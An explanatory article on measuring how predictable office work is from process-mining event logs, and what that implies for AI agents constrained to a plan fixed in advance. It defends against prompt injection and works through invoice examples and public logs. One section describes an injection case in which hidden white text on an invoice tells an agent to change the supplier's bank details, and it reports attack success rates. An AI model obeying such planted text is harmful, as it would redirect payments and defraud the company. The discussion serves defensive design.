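# How predictable computer work is, and what that means for agents held to a plan

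## What "predictable" means for computer work, and what a plan-constrained agent is

Much office work consists of using software to process items such as invoices, loan applications, insurance claims, and help requests one at a time. Anyone who automates this work needs to know how much of it is routine. The question also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Some designers protect their agents from manipulation by fixing the plan of action before the agent reads anything an outsider may have written, so these agents can finish only work whose steps someone could foresee.

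### One invoice, and the words for describing it

At an invented but ordinary company, a supplier's invoice arrives by email. A clerk enters it in the accounting program, finds the purchase order (the company's order for the goods), checks that the two amounts agree, gets a manager's approval and schedules the payment. Most invoices go this way. Occasionally there is no purchase order because someone ordered by telephone, and the clerk has to find out who. Other times the invoice is for £1,150 and the order for £1,000, so the clerk writes to the supplier. Or the paperwork is fine but the accounting program shows an unexpected screen, such as a notice that the supplier's record needs a new tax code before anyone can save it.

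Process mining, the study of business work through the records that software keeps of it, has terms for this. An event log records steps, and each entry gives at least the case it belongs to, the activity and the time (Taymouri, La Rosa and colleagues, 2019, *Business Process Variant Analysis*). A case is one item of work followed from start to finish, such as one invoice. Its trace is the ordered list of recorded steps, such as enter, find order, compare, approve, pay. A variant is a distinct sequence of steps, which several cases can share. Taymouri and colleagues use "variant" more broadly, for any group of cases with an attribute in common, such as the country, but the narrower sense is the useful one for judging plans. Their sample log, from an online shop, has four cases and three variants. Two customers order, pay in cash and get approval. Another orders, pays by card and gets approval.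 The last orders, pays by card, is refused, pays in cash and then gets approval.

An exception is a case or moment that the prepared procedure, script or plan does not cover, so what counts as an exception depends on the preparation. An invoice with a wrong amount is an exception for a clerk whose instructions describe only the usual path. Once the company writes a rule for wrong amounts, such invoices are no longer exceptions, even if they are still uncommon.

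Granularity is how finely one describes the work. The company's event log might show five steps for an invoice. A UI log, which records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screens, might show a hundred for the same invoice, and two clerks would rarely produce the same hundred in the same order. The unexpected screen appears only in the UI log. The clerk types in a tax code and saves, and the event log still shows the same five steps. So a figure for predictability means little unless one knows the granularity.

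### Three questions behind one word

Someone with the company's past records can check whether a new invoice follows a path that earlier invoices took. The check compares whole traces, so no one can finish it until the company has paid.

Work can also be predictable in the sense that the next step is easy to guess from everything that has happened to the invoice so far. A case can be unfamiliar as a whole even when each of its steps is easy to guess. If a guesser is right about each step 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a 20-step case right only about 36% of the time.

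For a planner, the question is instead whether a plan with branches, written before anyone opened the invoice, could have covered what then happened. The planner must have thought of the branch the invoice takes, but doesn't need to know in advance which branch that will be or how likely it is.

Suppose the plan is to look for the purchase order and, if there is none, ask the purchasing department for it. The next step is to compare the amounts on the order and the invoice and, if they differ, ask the supplier for a corrected invoice and compare again. When the amounts agree, the last steps are to get approval and pay. Now an invoice arrives with no order. The purchasing department supplies one, but the amounts differ. The supplier sends a correction, which is also wrong, and then a second, which is right. The manager approves and the company pays. Every step was in the plan, even though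 five years of records may contain no other invoice that went exactly this way. Guessing the next step from past cases would also have failed, at least after the first two comparisons, where approval usually follows but this time did not.

Taymouri and colleagues draw their online shop as a diagram with five activities, in which a refusal loops back to the choice of payment. If the shop refused a customer three times, the log would gain a new variant but the diagram would not change. Because one loop allows any number of variants, counting variants can make work look far less plannable than it is.

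The opposite also happens. Suppose the supplier encloses a letter requiring the company to register on the supplier's new portal before payment, following the attached instructions. A clerk who has read the letter knows exactly what to do next, but a planner who has not read it could not have written the steps it contains.

| The invoice | Has an earlier case taken this path? | Is the next step easy to guess? | Could a plan have covered it? |
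|---|---|---|---|
| Order found, amounts agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order missing, then two wrong amounts | Probably not | Not at the comparisons | Yes, with a branch and a loop |
| Unexpected screen | Yes in the event log, perhaps not in the UI log | Not before the screen appears | Only if the planner allowed for such screens |
| Supplier's letter with its own instructions | Probably not | Yes, after reading the letter | No |

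In *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. They judged whether someone could write a program for each task using only the user's request and a description of the site's functions. They found no task that required a new plan midway. *Position* assumes that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions, which current websites do not, and it includes no test of an actual agent.

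Hindsight can also easily distort judgments about what a planner "could have written". Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who mistypes "furniture" in a request. A program written in advance may search for the misspelt word, find nothing and stop, whereas an agent that looks at the empty result would correct the spelling and try again. A branch for empty results is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it first. The unexpected screen in the accounting program also looks foreseeable after the event, but we can't infer much from that about whether a planner, human or AI, would have foreseen it.

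### Agents that choose as they go, and agents held to a plan

Most current agents are reactive, meaning they choose each action after reading the result of the last one. The program shows the language model the goal, the history and the current screen. The model names an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Researchers often call this pattern ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It suits irregular work. Without being told to, a reactive agent can read the tax-code notice and look for the code, or write to the purchasing department when it finds no purchase order. Piet and colleagues add that the pattern needs little preparation for each site, since the agent uses the same pages as a person.

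The same loop is open to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for an agent in text it will read. A dishonest supplier could put white text on an invoice's white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the assistant should update the record before paying. A reactive agent reads this text just when it is deciding what to do next, and it has the clerk's authority to change the record. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists data theft and unauthorised use of tools among the possible results.

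Developers have had real success in training models to ignore such text. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, against 5.5 per cent for the previous model. The success rate also depends heavily on the attack's route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of those hidden in content that an agent processed. These low rates are more worrying for an agent that pays invoices than for one that summarises web pages, because an attacker can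 send many invoices and needs only one to work. Even for Opus 5 in the browser, zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, and attackers do not restrict themselves to the scenarios in a test.

A plan-constrained agent may take only the actions allowed by a plan fixed before it reads untrusted content, so the defence does not rely on the model resisting hostile instructions. Other names for the idea include "plan-then-execute", "compile-and-execute" and, in *SPA* (2026), "plan-first" defences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan is to read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it cannot change the recipient or add another action. For the invoice, a sensible plan takes the bank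 account from the company's own records and contains no step that edits those records, so the white text cannot change which account is used.

The protection covers the choice of actions but not the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. False information can still make the agent take the wrong branch of the plan. For example, the invoice plan may use a model to judge whether the supplier's explanation for a higher price is acceptable. If the supplier's wording sways that judgment, the agent will pay by a route that the plan allows.

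### Why the protection depends on predictable work

A proof that such an agent is secure doesn't show how much work it can complete. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs of when an injection can make an agent with a fixed plan leak data that the plan would not otherwise leak. A monitor that refuses every action trivially passes this test, as Dongol points out, so whoever deploys the agent has to check separately that it completes its tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this trade-off and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

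The drawbacks of holding an agent to a plan depend on how much the planner can foresee. Foerster and colleagues base their design on the claim that work in user interfaces is "structurally predictable", meaning that at each step a planner can list in advance the situations the agent might meet. Their plans for agents that work by looking at screens and clicking had about 40 branches on average, and roughly half of the plan's nodes were fallbacks that a given run never used. Plans for a benchmark in which agents call named functions, such as one for sending an email, had fewer than 4 branches. The tasks differed as well as the interfaces, so the size of each action can't explain the whole gap. It clearly matters, though, because a plan that calls a "record invoice" function doesn't need a branch for the tax-code screen if the function handles that step.

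A planner could add a last branch that tells the agent to do whatever seems sensible, but that brings back the reactive agent and its weakness. The last branch could instead hand the case to a person. That covers every invoice, but an agent that reaches this branch often will finish few of them itself. The agent could also write a new plan based on what it has found, but if that plan draws on the supplier's text, the supplier again influences which actions the agent takes. With the letter about the portal, an honest request to register can look exactly like a fraudulent one, so a plan-constrained agent that refuses the fraudulent request will refuse the honest one too. Each exception therefore takes somebody's time, gives up some of the security that justified the plan, or leaves the invoice unpaid.

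Better models change this tradeoff but don't remove it. If the success rate of injections keeps falling, a reactive agent will be good enough for more kinds of low-stakes work, and fewer people will accept a fixed plan. When a single successful injection can do serious harm, as with payments, a guarantee about the agent's actions is more valuable, and so is knowing how often the plan will run out.

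### What each kind of evidence can measure

Five kinds of evidence help to estimate that frequency. None is a representative sample of all computer work, and they lean in different directions.

Event logs show how often cases repeat a familiar path. They can cover every case a system handled over months or years, but they record only business steps. An unexpected screen or a phone call about a missing order may leave no entry, so the work can look more regular in the log than it was for the clerk. In prediction experiments, researchers use the same sort of log to show a computer model the first steps of a case, then score its guess at the next one. The score measures how much the past of a case reveals about its future, which is more useful for an agent that takes in new information as it works than for a planner that must commit at the start.

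Observing people at their computers, in person or through UI logs, reveals unusual screens and workarounds. It can also exaggerate how much the work varies. For example, a clerk who enters the date before the amount produces a different sequence of clicks from one who enters the amount first, but the difference doesn't matter for planning. Close observation also takes time, so samples tend to be small.

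Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats a scripted sequence of actions in other programs' interfaces. It is the closest thing to a long trial of plans made in advance, and its failures show where real work departed from the script. But companies have good reason to automate their most regular work, which makes exceptions look rarer than they are elsewhere. Scripts with few branches make exceptions look more common, because they fail on cases that a fuller plan would have handled.

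Tests of plan-constrained agents address the planning question directly, but only on tasks that researchers have chosen. A benchmark task usually needs a clear request and a result that a program can check within minutes or hours, so it is hard to include work such as an invoice that is held up for nine days while the supplier works out the correct amount.

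## How predictability is measured from records of work

Several measures reduce an event log to one figure for predictability, and they can give conflicting results for the same work. An invented log of 1,000 paid invoices is enough to compare most of them. The table groups the invoices by how many share a variant.

| Invoices per variant | Number of variants | Invoices in all |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 |
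| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 1,000 |

### Counting the variants

The crudest measure is the share of distinct traces, which is the number of variants, V, divided by the number of cases, n:

share of distinct traces = V / n = 63 / 1,000 = 6.3%

A low share means a lot of repetition, but the share also depends on how many cases the company has recorded. A random sample of 100 of these invoices would contain about 12 variants, so the share would be about 12%, even though the work is the same. This makes it hard to compare logs of different sizes by their shares.

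Someone writing a script will usually care more about the coverage of the k commonest variants. If c₁ is the number of cases in the commonest variant, c₂ the number in the next, and so on, then:

coverage of the top k = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / n

The most common variant covers 60% of the invoices, the top two cover 80%, and the top three cover 90%. The next ten variants raise coverage only to 94%, another ten raise it to 96%, and the last 4% takes 40 more. The 90% figure is fairly reliable because it is based on 900 invoices, but it would be the same whether the other 100 all followed a single fourth variant or each followed a different one.

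Trace entropy takes account of every variant. Rafiei and van der Aalst (2020), in *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining*, define it as:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of cases that follow variant v, and the sum runs over all the variants. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out which variant an invoice followed. For a log of this size, entropy can range from 0, if all the invoices followed one path, to log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, if no two were alike.

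The most common variant contributes 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6), or 0.44 bits, of entropy. The top three together contribute 1.24 bits. The other 60 variants cover only a tenth of the invoices but contribute 0.90 bits, or two-fifths of the total of about 2.14. Since 2 to the power of 2.14 is about 4.4, the log is as varied as one with between four and five equally common variants.

Rafiei and van der Aalst use the measure to judge how much a log reveals about people, such as patients. Someone who knows a few of a patient's treatments can look for the traces that contain them. The lower the entropy of those traces, the more confidently they can infer the patient's whole sequence of treatments, even without knowing which trace is the patient's. In *Entropy as a Measure of Log Variability*, Back, Debois and Slaats (2019) explored using entropy to choose between process mining programs that describe work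 as a flow diagram and those that describe it as a set of rules. They assumed that rules are better suited to highly varied work.

All these measures treat two variants as either the same or different, even if they differ only in the order of two harmless checks. High trace entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean the work is hard to plan.

### Uncertainty about the next step

Entropy can also describe a case that is still in progress. A prefix is the steps of a case up to a given moment, and next-step entropy is the average uncertainty about what follows it. Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, use this formula:

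H(next step | prefix) = −Σ P(σ) Σ P(a | σ) log₂ P(a | σ)

P(σ) is the fraction of prefixes in the log that are σ, and P(a | σ) is the fraction of times that step a came next after σ. The inner sum, over the possible next steps, gives the uncertainty after one prefix. The outer sum averages this uncertainty over all prefixes, weighting each by P(σ).

In a separate example log of ten invoices, eight go "enter, approve, pay" and two go "enter, query, pay". After "enter", the next step is "approve" eight times and "query" twice, so the uncertainty about the next step is 0.72 bits. After "enter, approve" or "enter, query", the next step is always "pay", so the uncertainty is 0. A step follows a prefix 20 times in the log, and in ten of those cases the prefix is "enter". The average uncertainty is therefore half of 0.72, or 0.36 bits.

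The trace entropy of these ten invoices is 0.72 bits, twice their next-step entropy. When all cases begin with the same step, next-step entropy is trace entropy divided by the average number of steps left to guess, which here is two. Long cases can therefore have low next-step entropy even when nobody could predict their whole sequence of steps.

Sparse data can cause a worse problem by making unpredictable work look predictable. Suppose clerks compare the amounts, then approve half of all invoices and query the other half, and nothing earlier in the record helps predict which. The true uncertainty is 1 bit. If 1,000 invoices have the same prefix up to this point, about 500 will go each way and the measured entropy will be close to 1 bit. But suppose the clerks first make a dozen small checks in whatever order they like, so that every invoice has a different prefix. Each prefix then has only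 one recorded continuation, so the measured entropy is 0 even though the true uncertainty is still 1 bit.

The error shrinks when each prefix appears more often. With two invoices per prefix, both go the same way half the time, so the measured entropy averages 0.5 bits. With ten, it averages 0.92 bits.

Real logs can have this problem on a large scale. Weytjens and Weber calculated next-step entropy for seven public logs, and BPI15 had the lowest, at 0.25 bits. They take low entropy as a sign that the next step is highly predictable, yet every model they tried did badly on this log, which they attribute to its 324 kinds of step. The entropy is low because the data are sparse. Of the log's 201,243 prefixes, 168,344 are distinct, so at least two-thirds must occur only once and add nothing to the measured entropy. The log also has only 4,411 cases, with about 46 prefixes each. Even if every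 trace were different, its next-step entropy could not exceed log₂ 4,411 divided by the number of prefixes per case, or about 0.27 bits, which is only slightly above the measured 0.25.

Trace entropy has the opposite fault, because it approaches its maximum when most traces are unique. The same sparse log can therefore look highly unpredictable by trace entropy and almost fully predictable by next-step entropy. A fairer way to measure how predictable the next step is would be to guess it in cases left out of the calculation, as prediction experiments do.

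The names of these measures also vary. In *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025), "prefix entropy" describes how varied the prefixes are, regardless of what follows them. The "variant entropy" in *Mind the Gap* (2025) is based on a graph of all the prefixes and differs from trace entropy.

### Estimating what the log has not yet shown

The 63 variants cover all 1,000 invoices because they come from those invoices. A plan has to work for the next invoice, which may not follow any of the variants.

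Biologists have the same problem when they catch animals and wonder how many species they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a remarkably simple answer and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, who had worked on the idea while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, then:

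chance that the next one is new ≈ f₁ / n

With variants as the species, this Good-Turing estimate is 40 / 1,000, or 4%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an easy way to see why it works. We can take each invoice out of the log in turn and check whether any of the other 999 follows the same variant. For 960 invoices, at least one does. The other 40 are one-offs, so each would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest, which makes the surprise rate 40 in 1,000.

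The same exercise can help a planner decide whether to write branches for the one-offs. Twenty invoices follow variants that occur exactly twice in the log. If any one of these invoices is removed, its variant occurs only once in the remaining log. This suggests that about 2% of future invoices should match one of the current one-offs. Although the 40 one-offs make up 4% of the log, writing branches for all of them should cover only about 2% more of future invoices.

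The number of variants still unseen is harder to estimate. The usual tool is the Chao1 estimate, which also needs f₂, the number of variants seen exactly twice:

variants in all ≈ V + f₁² / (2f₂) = 63 + 1,600 / 20 = 143

(If f₂ is 0, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2.) One can derive the estimate of 80 unseen variants from the two percentages above. The 40 one-offs should account for about 2% of future invoices, so each should appear about once in 2,000 invoices. The unseen variants together should account for 4%. If each is as common as a typical one-off, it takes 80 of them to make up that 4%.

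The unseen ones may well be rarer than those seen once, in which case there are more than 80. Chao, Kubota and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, therefore describe Chao1 as a lower bound in general. It is nearly unbiased when the unseen species are about as common as those seen once. Chao and colleagues regard the total number of species as the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because no sample can rule out extremely rare species.

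So the log contains at most about 44% of the variants (63 of 143), but about 96% of future invoices should follow one of those 63. If the 80 unseen variants are equally common, the next 1,000 invoices will include about 40 that match nothing in the log, and these will reveal about 31 new variants. A manager deciding how many clerks to keep for odd cases needs to know the share of invoices expected to follow an unseen variant, which is about 4%. Listing every path an agent might ever take would mean finding at least 80 more variants.

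The 4% is also less sensitive to recording errors than the Chao1 estimate. If ten of the one-offs are ordinary invoices with a recording mistake, correcting them lowers the chance of a new variant from 4% to 3%, but it lowers the Chao1 estimate from 143 variants to 98.

### How these methods came into process mining, and what they assume

Process mining usually relies on the log being complete. In *Is My Event Log Complete?*, van Hee, Liu and Sidorova (2011) pointed out that this is hard to check. In *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs*, Pei, Wen and colleagues (2021) treated checking completeness as a species estimation problem and compared the available statistical methods on real and artificial logs. In *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery (Extended Abstract)*, Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) also used estimators from biodiversity research.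 They treated a log as a sample of everything the system could do, and argued that whether the sample is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to know.

The analyst has to choose what counts as a species. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that accepts single activities, pairs of consecutive steps, longer runs of steps or whole variants as species.

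Whether we count new variants or new pairs of steps matters a great deal for planning. If a supplier sends four wrong corrections in a row, and no earlier supplier has sent more than two, the invoice follows a new variant but contains no new pair of steps. Suppose that in the log of 1,000 invoices, only two pairs of steps occur in just one invoice each. If we compare each invoice with all the others, at most two will contain a pair found nowhere else, so the chance that the next invoice contains a new pair is about 0.2%, against 4% for a new variant. A plan with loops needs the steps and the links between them, so the smaller figure is closer to what a planner wants to know. It is still only a rough guide, since a plan may allow two corrections and then stop.

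The estimates rest on assumptions that office work only partly meets. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) set out most of them in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*. One is that the number of species is finite. Strictly speaking, a process with a loop violates this assumption when the species are variants, because another round of the loop always gives another possible variant. There is then no finite total for Chao1 to estimate. The Good-Turing chance is still usable, because Good found that an infinite number of species would make practically no difference to it.

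The methods also assume that every species would eventually turn up again, which is untrue of recording errors that happen only once. For this reason, Imenkamp and colleagues prefer coverage to completeness, and they expect coverage to approach 100% as the sample grows, even with such errors. They are right if the errors become a smaller share of the log. If the software garbles 1% of all traces, each differently, at least 1% of the traces in the log will be unique, however long it gets.

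Cases should also be independent, but invoices often aren't. A supplier with a faulty template may send four odd invoices in one week. Each matches the other three, so none counts as a surprise, even though the first would have surprised the clerk. Leaving out a week of invoices at a time, instead of a single invoice, would correct for this.

The strongest assumption is that the process does not change. Suppose the company starts requiring a tax check on every invoice. Every invoice then follows a new variant, but the formula applied to the old log still gives 4%. Abandoned variants also stay in the count, which makes the log look like a better guide to the future than it is.

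To check whether the process has changed, an analyst can sort the invoices by date and count how many of the last 200 follow a variant that does not appear in the first 800. If the process is steady, the count should be about nine. If it is 30, the process has probably changed, and the estimates from the whole log are of little use for planning.

Imenkamp and colleagues handle change by using only a recent window of events and adjusting its length as the work becomes more or less varied. In their tests on real logs, this gave more accurate process models than fixed-length windows. A short window keeps up with changes, but it holds fewer cases, so its estimates are rougher.

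## What business event logs show

Process mining researchers test their methods on the same few dozen logs from real organisations, many of which anyone can download. The most regular logs average hundreds of cases per variant (a distinct sequence of steps), while in the least regular almost every case has its own variant.

A log of traffic fines from an Italian local police force is one of the most regular. Its 150,370 cases follow only 231 distinct sequences of steps. In *Navigating Process Mining*, Kovács and Jlidi (2024) found that 56,482 of the fines, or 38%, went through the same five steps, ending in credit collection. (Their text mistakenly gives the share as 2.8%.) About 96% of the 58,997 fines that ended in credit collection took this path.

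A hospital's log of patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening infection, has 846 variants in 1,050 cases, so at least 642 cases must have followed a path that no other case shared. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case follows a new path is therefore at least 61%. The difference in size between the two logs can't explain the contrast, since a sample of 1,050 fines could contain at most 231 variants, or 22% of the number of cases.

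The table compares these two logs with other public ones. Most of the case and variant counts come from *The Connection between Process Complexity of Event Sequences and Models* (Augusto, Mendling and colleagues, 2021). Most of the coverage figures are based on *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling (Extended version)* (Nour Eldin, Dalmas and Gaaloul, 2024), which removed rare traces from several logs and reported how many cases and variants remained. Those coverage figures are the number of remaining cases divided by the original number.

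| Log | Cases | Variants | Share of distinct traces | Coverage of the commonest variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 0.2% | Top 1: 38% |
| Domestic travel claims | 10,500 | 99 | 0.9% | Top 8: 94% |
| Purchasing (largest part) | 220,810 | 2,706 | 1.2% | Not available |
| International travel claims | 6,449 | 753 | 11.7% | Top 293: 93% |
| Travel permits | 7,065 | 1,478 | 20.9% | Top 385: 85% |
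| Loan applications, 2012 | 13,087 | 4,366 | 33.4% | Top 612: 71% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 31,509 | about 15,930 | 51% | Top 2,023: 56% |
| Sepsis care | 1,050 | 846 | 80.6% | Top 1: at most 20% |
| Building permits, one Dutch municipality | 1,199 | about 1,170 | 98% | Top 15: 4% |

The variant counts for the 2017 loans and the building permits are estimates. *Timeline-based Process Discovery* (2024) reports 31,509 applications in the full loan log. Nour Eldin and colleagues kept 17,602 of them after filtering, in 2,023 variants. If each of the other 13,907 followed a unique path, the full log has 15,930 variants. That is the maximum, and it is probably close to the true number. The same calculation gives the published number of variants for three of the travel logs and agrees with the published share for the 2012 loans. It gives far too many for the domestic travel claims, where the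 filter must also have removed variants that several claims shared.

The unusual loan applications also took more work. In the 2017 log, the applications that Nour Eldin and colleagues removed had about 50 recorded steps on average, compared with 28 for the ones they kept. The removed applications were 44% of the total but contained 58% of the steps. In the 2012 log, the unusual applications were 29% of the total and contained 64% of the steps. A lender that automated only the paths shared by at least two applications would therefore automate a much smaller share of the work than of the applications.

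### How much the logs differ, and what filtering hides

*Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (Augusto, Conforti and colleagues, 2017) benchmarks seven programs that turn a log into a process model, a diagram of the possible steps and the order they can come in. The share of distinct traces ranged from 0.2% to 80.6% in its twelve public logs, and from 0.01% to 99.9% in twelve private logs from companies around the world. The private log with the least variety relative to its size had 787,657 cases, averaging two steps each. The one with the most had 225 cases, averaging 40 steps each, and no two were alike. In another private log, all 739 cases went through the same six steps.

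The 2021 study added eight logs to these 24, making the largest collection its authors knew of in process mining. In twelve of the 32 logs, less than 10% of the traces were distinct. The share was between 10% and 50% in fourteen logs and above 50% in the other six. The median was about 20%.

These figures make work look more regular than it was, because Augusto and colleagues had filtered infrequent behaviour out of seven of the logs. Without the filter, the programs' models of these logs scored close to zero for accuracy or could not be scored. The filter cut the 2017 loan log from 31,509 cases to 21,861 and the share of distinct traces from about 51% to 40%.

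The effect on the building permits was much larger. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* (2023) gives 1,199 cases for the first municipality, and by the estimate above about 98% of the traces are distinct. The benchmark's filtered version has 902 cases, and 33% of the traces are distinct. Unless the two teams labelled the steps differently, the filter must have deleted rare steps from within traces as well as removing whole cases. If only 44 of the original permits shared a path with another permit, removing cases alone would have left at least 873 variants among the remaining 902, but the filtered log has only about 295.

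Filtering helps produce a readable diagram of the usual process, but it removes much of the evidence about how often a plan will run out. Without the filter, the benchmark's range for public logs would be from 0.2% to at least 98%.

### One loan process at several levels of detail

The 31,509 applications in the 2017 loan log follow about 15,930 variants if one counts every recorded event. Rafiei and van der Aalst used a version of the log with only ten activities, all of them stages of the application itself. In that version, the same applications follow 102 variants, and the share of distinct traces falls from 51% to 0.3%.

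*The Interplay Between High-Level Problems and The Process Instances* (2023) describes three kinds of event in the full log. Some events record changes in the state of the application, such as its submission. Others record changes in the state of an offer that the lender makes to the customer. The rest track employees' tasks, such as calling the customer about an offer, and include when someone suspends or resumes one. Two applications can therefore go through identical stages and still have different traces because an employee suspended a task in only one of them.

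How regular a log looks also depends on what counts as a case. Nour Eldin and colleagues also used a version of the log in which each case is a single offer, and six variants, each three to five steps long, together covered 40,754 offers. But a customer can receive several offers, and their steps can overlap in time. If two offers each go through the same four steps, those eight steps can appear in the log in 14 different orders. With three offers, there are 462 possible orders. Grouping offers by application can therefore produce irregular traces even when each offer follows a very regular process.

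The purchasing log, from a multinational paint company, avoids some of this because each case is a single item. *A Systematic Literature Review on Process-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) counts 251,734 items in 76,349 purchase documents. If each case were a whole document, its trace would mix the steps for more than three items on average, and there would be many more variants. An agent processing a whole purchase order would face that mixture, though it could follow a short plan that repeats the same steps for each item.

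Neither 102 nor 15,930 measures how many branches a plan for loan applications would need. The larger number includes pauses and overlaps that a plan could ignore, and the smaller one leaves out work that an agent would have to do. For example, checking a customer's documents may take several actions and a judgment about a missing payslip, but may count as a single change in the application's state.

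### Why simple rules produce many variants

Suppose a company has a short procedure for invoices. A clerk makes three checks in any order. Two further steps, a tax check and a second signature, apply only to some invoices. If the amount is wrong, the clerk asks for a correction, up to four times. There are six possible orders for the three checks, four combinations of the two optional steps, and five possible numbers of corrections, from none to four. Multiplying these gives 120 variants. With five checks instead of three, there would be 2,400.

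Real logs also show signs that repeated steps create variety. One part of the purchasing log in the 2021 study has only five kinds of step, but its 15,129 items follow 3,159 variants. The average trace has 19 steps and the longest has 794, so most of the variety must come from repeating those steps. In the sepsis log, the longest trace has 185 steps of at most 16 kinds, so at least one kind must occur 12 or more times.

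Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa (2022), in *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery*, use these patterns to judge whether a process model allows for cases the log doesn't contain. They argue that a model should represent a repeating sequence as a loop, and steps that appear in different orders as parallel work. If the log shows two or three rounds of corrections, the model should also allow a fourth. This is sensible for most office work, but it can be wrong. For example, a company may send a supplier's third wrong invoice to the legal department, and that rule won't appear in the log if no supplier has yet sent three.

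Augusto and colleagues also report a measure of similarity that depends less on whole paths. It scores how much two cases overlap in their links, meaning which step directly follows which. The average over all pairs of cases is 0.26 for sepsis care, 0.37 for traffic fines and 0.69 for the filtered 2017 loan log. By this measure, two loan applications are on average more alike than two traffic fines, even though 40% of the traces in that loan log are distinct, against 0.2% of the fines. A fine paid immediately has no links in common with one that goes through a penalty to credit collection, while two loan applications mostly go through the same links in different combinations. A planner would need quite different branches for the two fines, but might cover both applications with the same loop.

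### What lies behind the differences

Analysts use variant analysis, a branch of process mining, to look for the reasons that cases differ. They split the log into groups by an attribute, such as country, and compare the groups' steps and speed. For example, one group may often skip a step that another almost never skips. The survey by Taymouri and colleagues attributes such differences to circumstances, people and deliberate business decisions. A multinational may handle orders differently in different countries, or even in different regions of one country. An insurer's claims centres, and the teams within one centre, may also have their own ways of working.

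The reason cases differ affects whether a plan made in advance can handle them. If the steps depend on the country, the planner can choose the right plan before opening anything from outside. If two teams do the same checks in different orders out of habit, the planner can pick either order. If the difference depends on something that emerges partway through, such as a missing document, the plan needs a branch that someone thought to include. All three produce extra variants in a log, but only the last is a real difficulty for the plan.

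Logs of the same kind of building permit application differ considerably across five Dutch municipalities. Even in the benchmark's filtered versions, the average trace has 24 steps in one municipality and 36 in another, and the share of distinct traces ranges from 33% to 62%. Some of that may reflect differences in how the offices record their work. Either way, a plan based on one municipality's log would be a poor guide to another's log.

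Splitting a log can also reveal irregular work that doesn't show in the total. In the largest part of the purchasing log, 1.2% of the traces are distinct, but in the part with only five kinds of step, 21% are. Together, the two parts would have at most 2.5% distinct traces, because the larger part has almost 15 times as many items. A manager who saw only the combined figure might expect an agent to do equally well on both.

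### Models that fit the work and models that constrain it

A process model can allow many paths, so it resembles a plan more closely than a list of variants does. Researchers judge these models mainly by fitness and precision, which both range from 0 to 1.

Fitness is how much of the recorded behaviour a model allows. A program measures it by lining up each trace with the most similar path the model allows. Taymouri and colleagues apply this to their online shop, where the model requires an order, then payment, then approval, but in their example trace approval comes before payment. The order and the payment match, but the early approval appears only in the trace and the late approval only in the model. Two of the four entries match, so the fitness is 0.5 in the simplest version of the measure. The benchmark uses a more elaborate version and averages it over the log.

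Precision measures how little behaviour a model allows beyond what the log records. A model with a precision of 1 allows only sequences that occur in the log. Augusto and colleagues describe a model that fixes only the first and last steps and lets the others happen in any order, any number of times. It has perfect fitness for their small example log, but low precision because it also allows infinitely many sequences that are not in the log.

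The benchmark's scores for two of the programs, Inductive Miner and Split Miner, show how the two measures can conflict. These are the results with the programs' default settings:

| Log | Program | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | Inductive Miner | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Traffic fines | Split Miner | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis care | Inductive Miner | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Sepsis care | Split Miner | 0.73 | 0.86 |

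For the traffic fines, Split Miner found a model that allows nearly everything in the log and almost nothing else. For sepsis care, the model that fits nearly everything in the log also allows much that never happened, and the more precise model fits much less well. When Augusto and colleagues tuned the settings for the best balance, Split Miner's sepsis model reached a fitness of 0.85, but its precision fell to 0.73. No program produced a sepsis model that scored above 0.75 on both measures.

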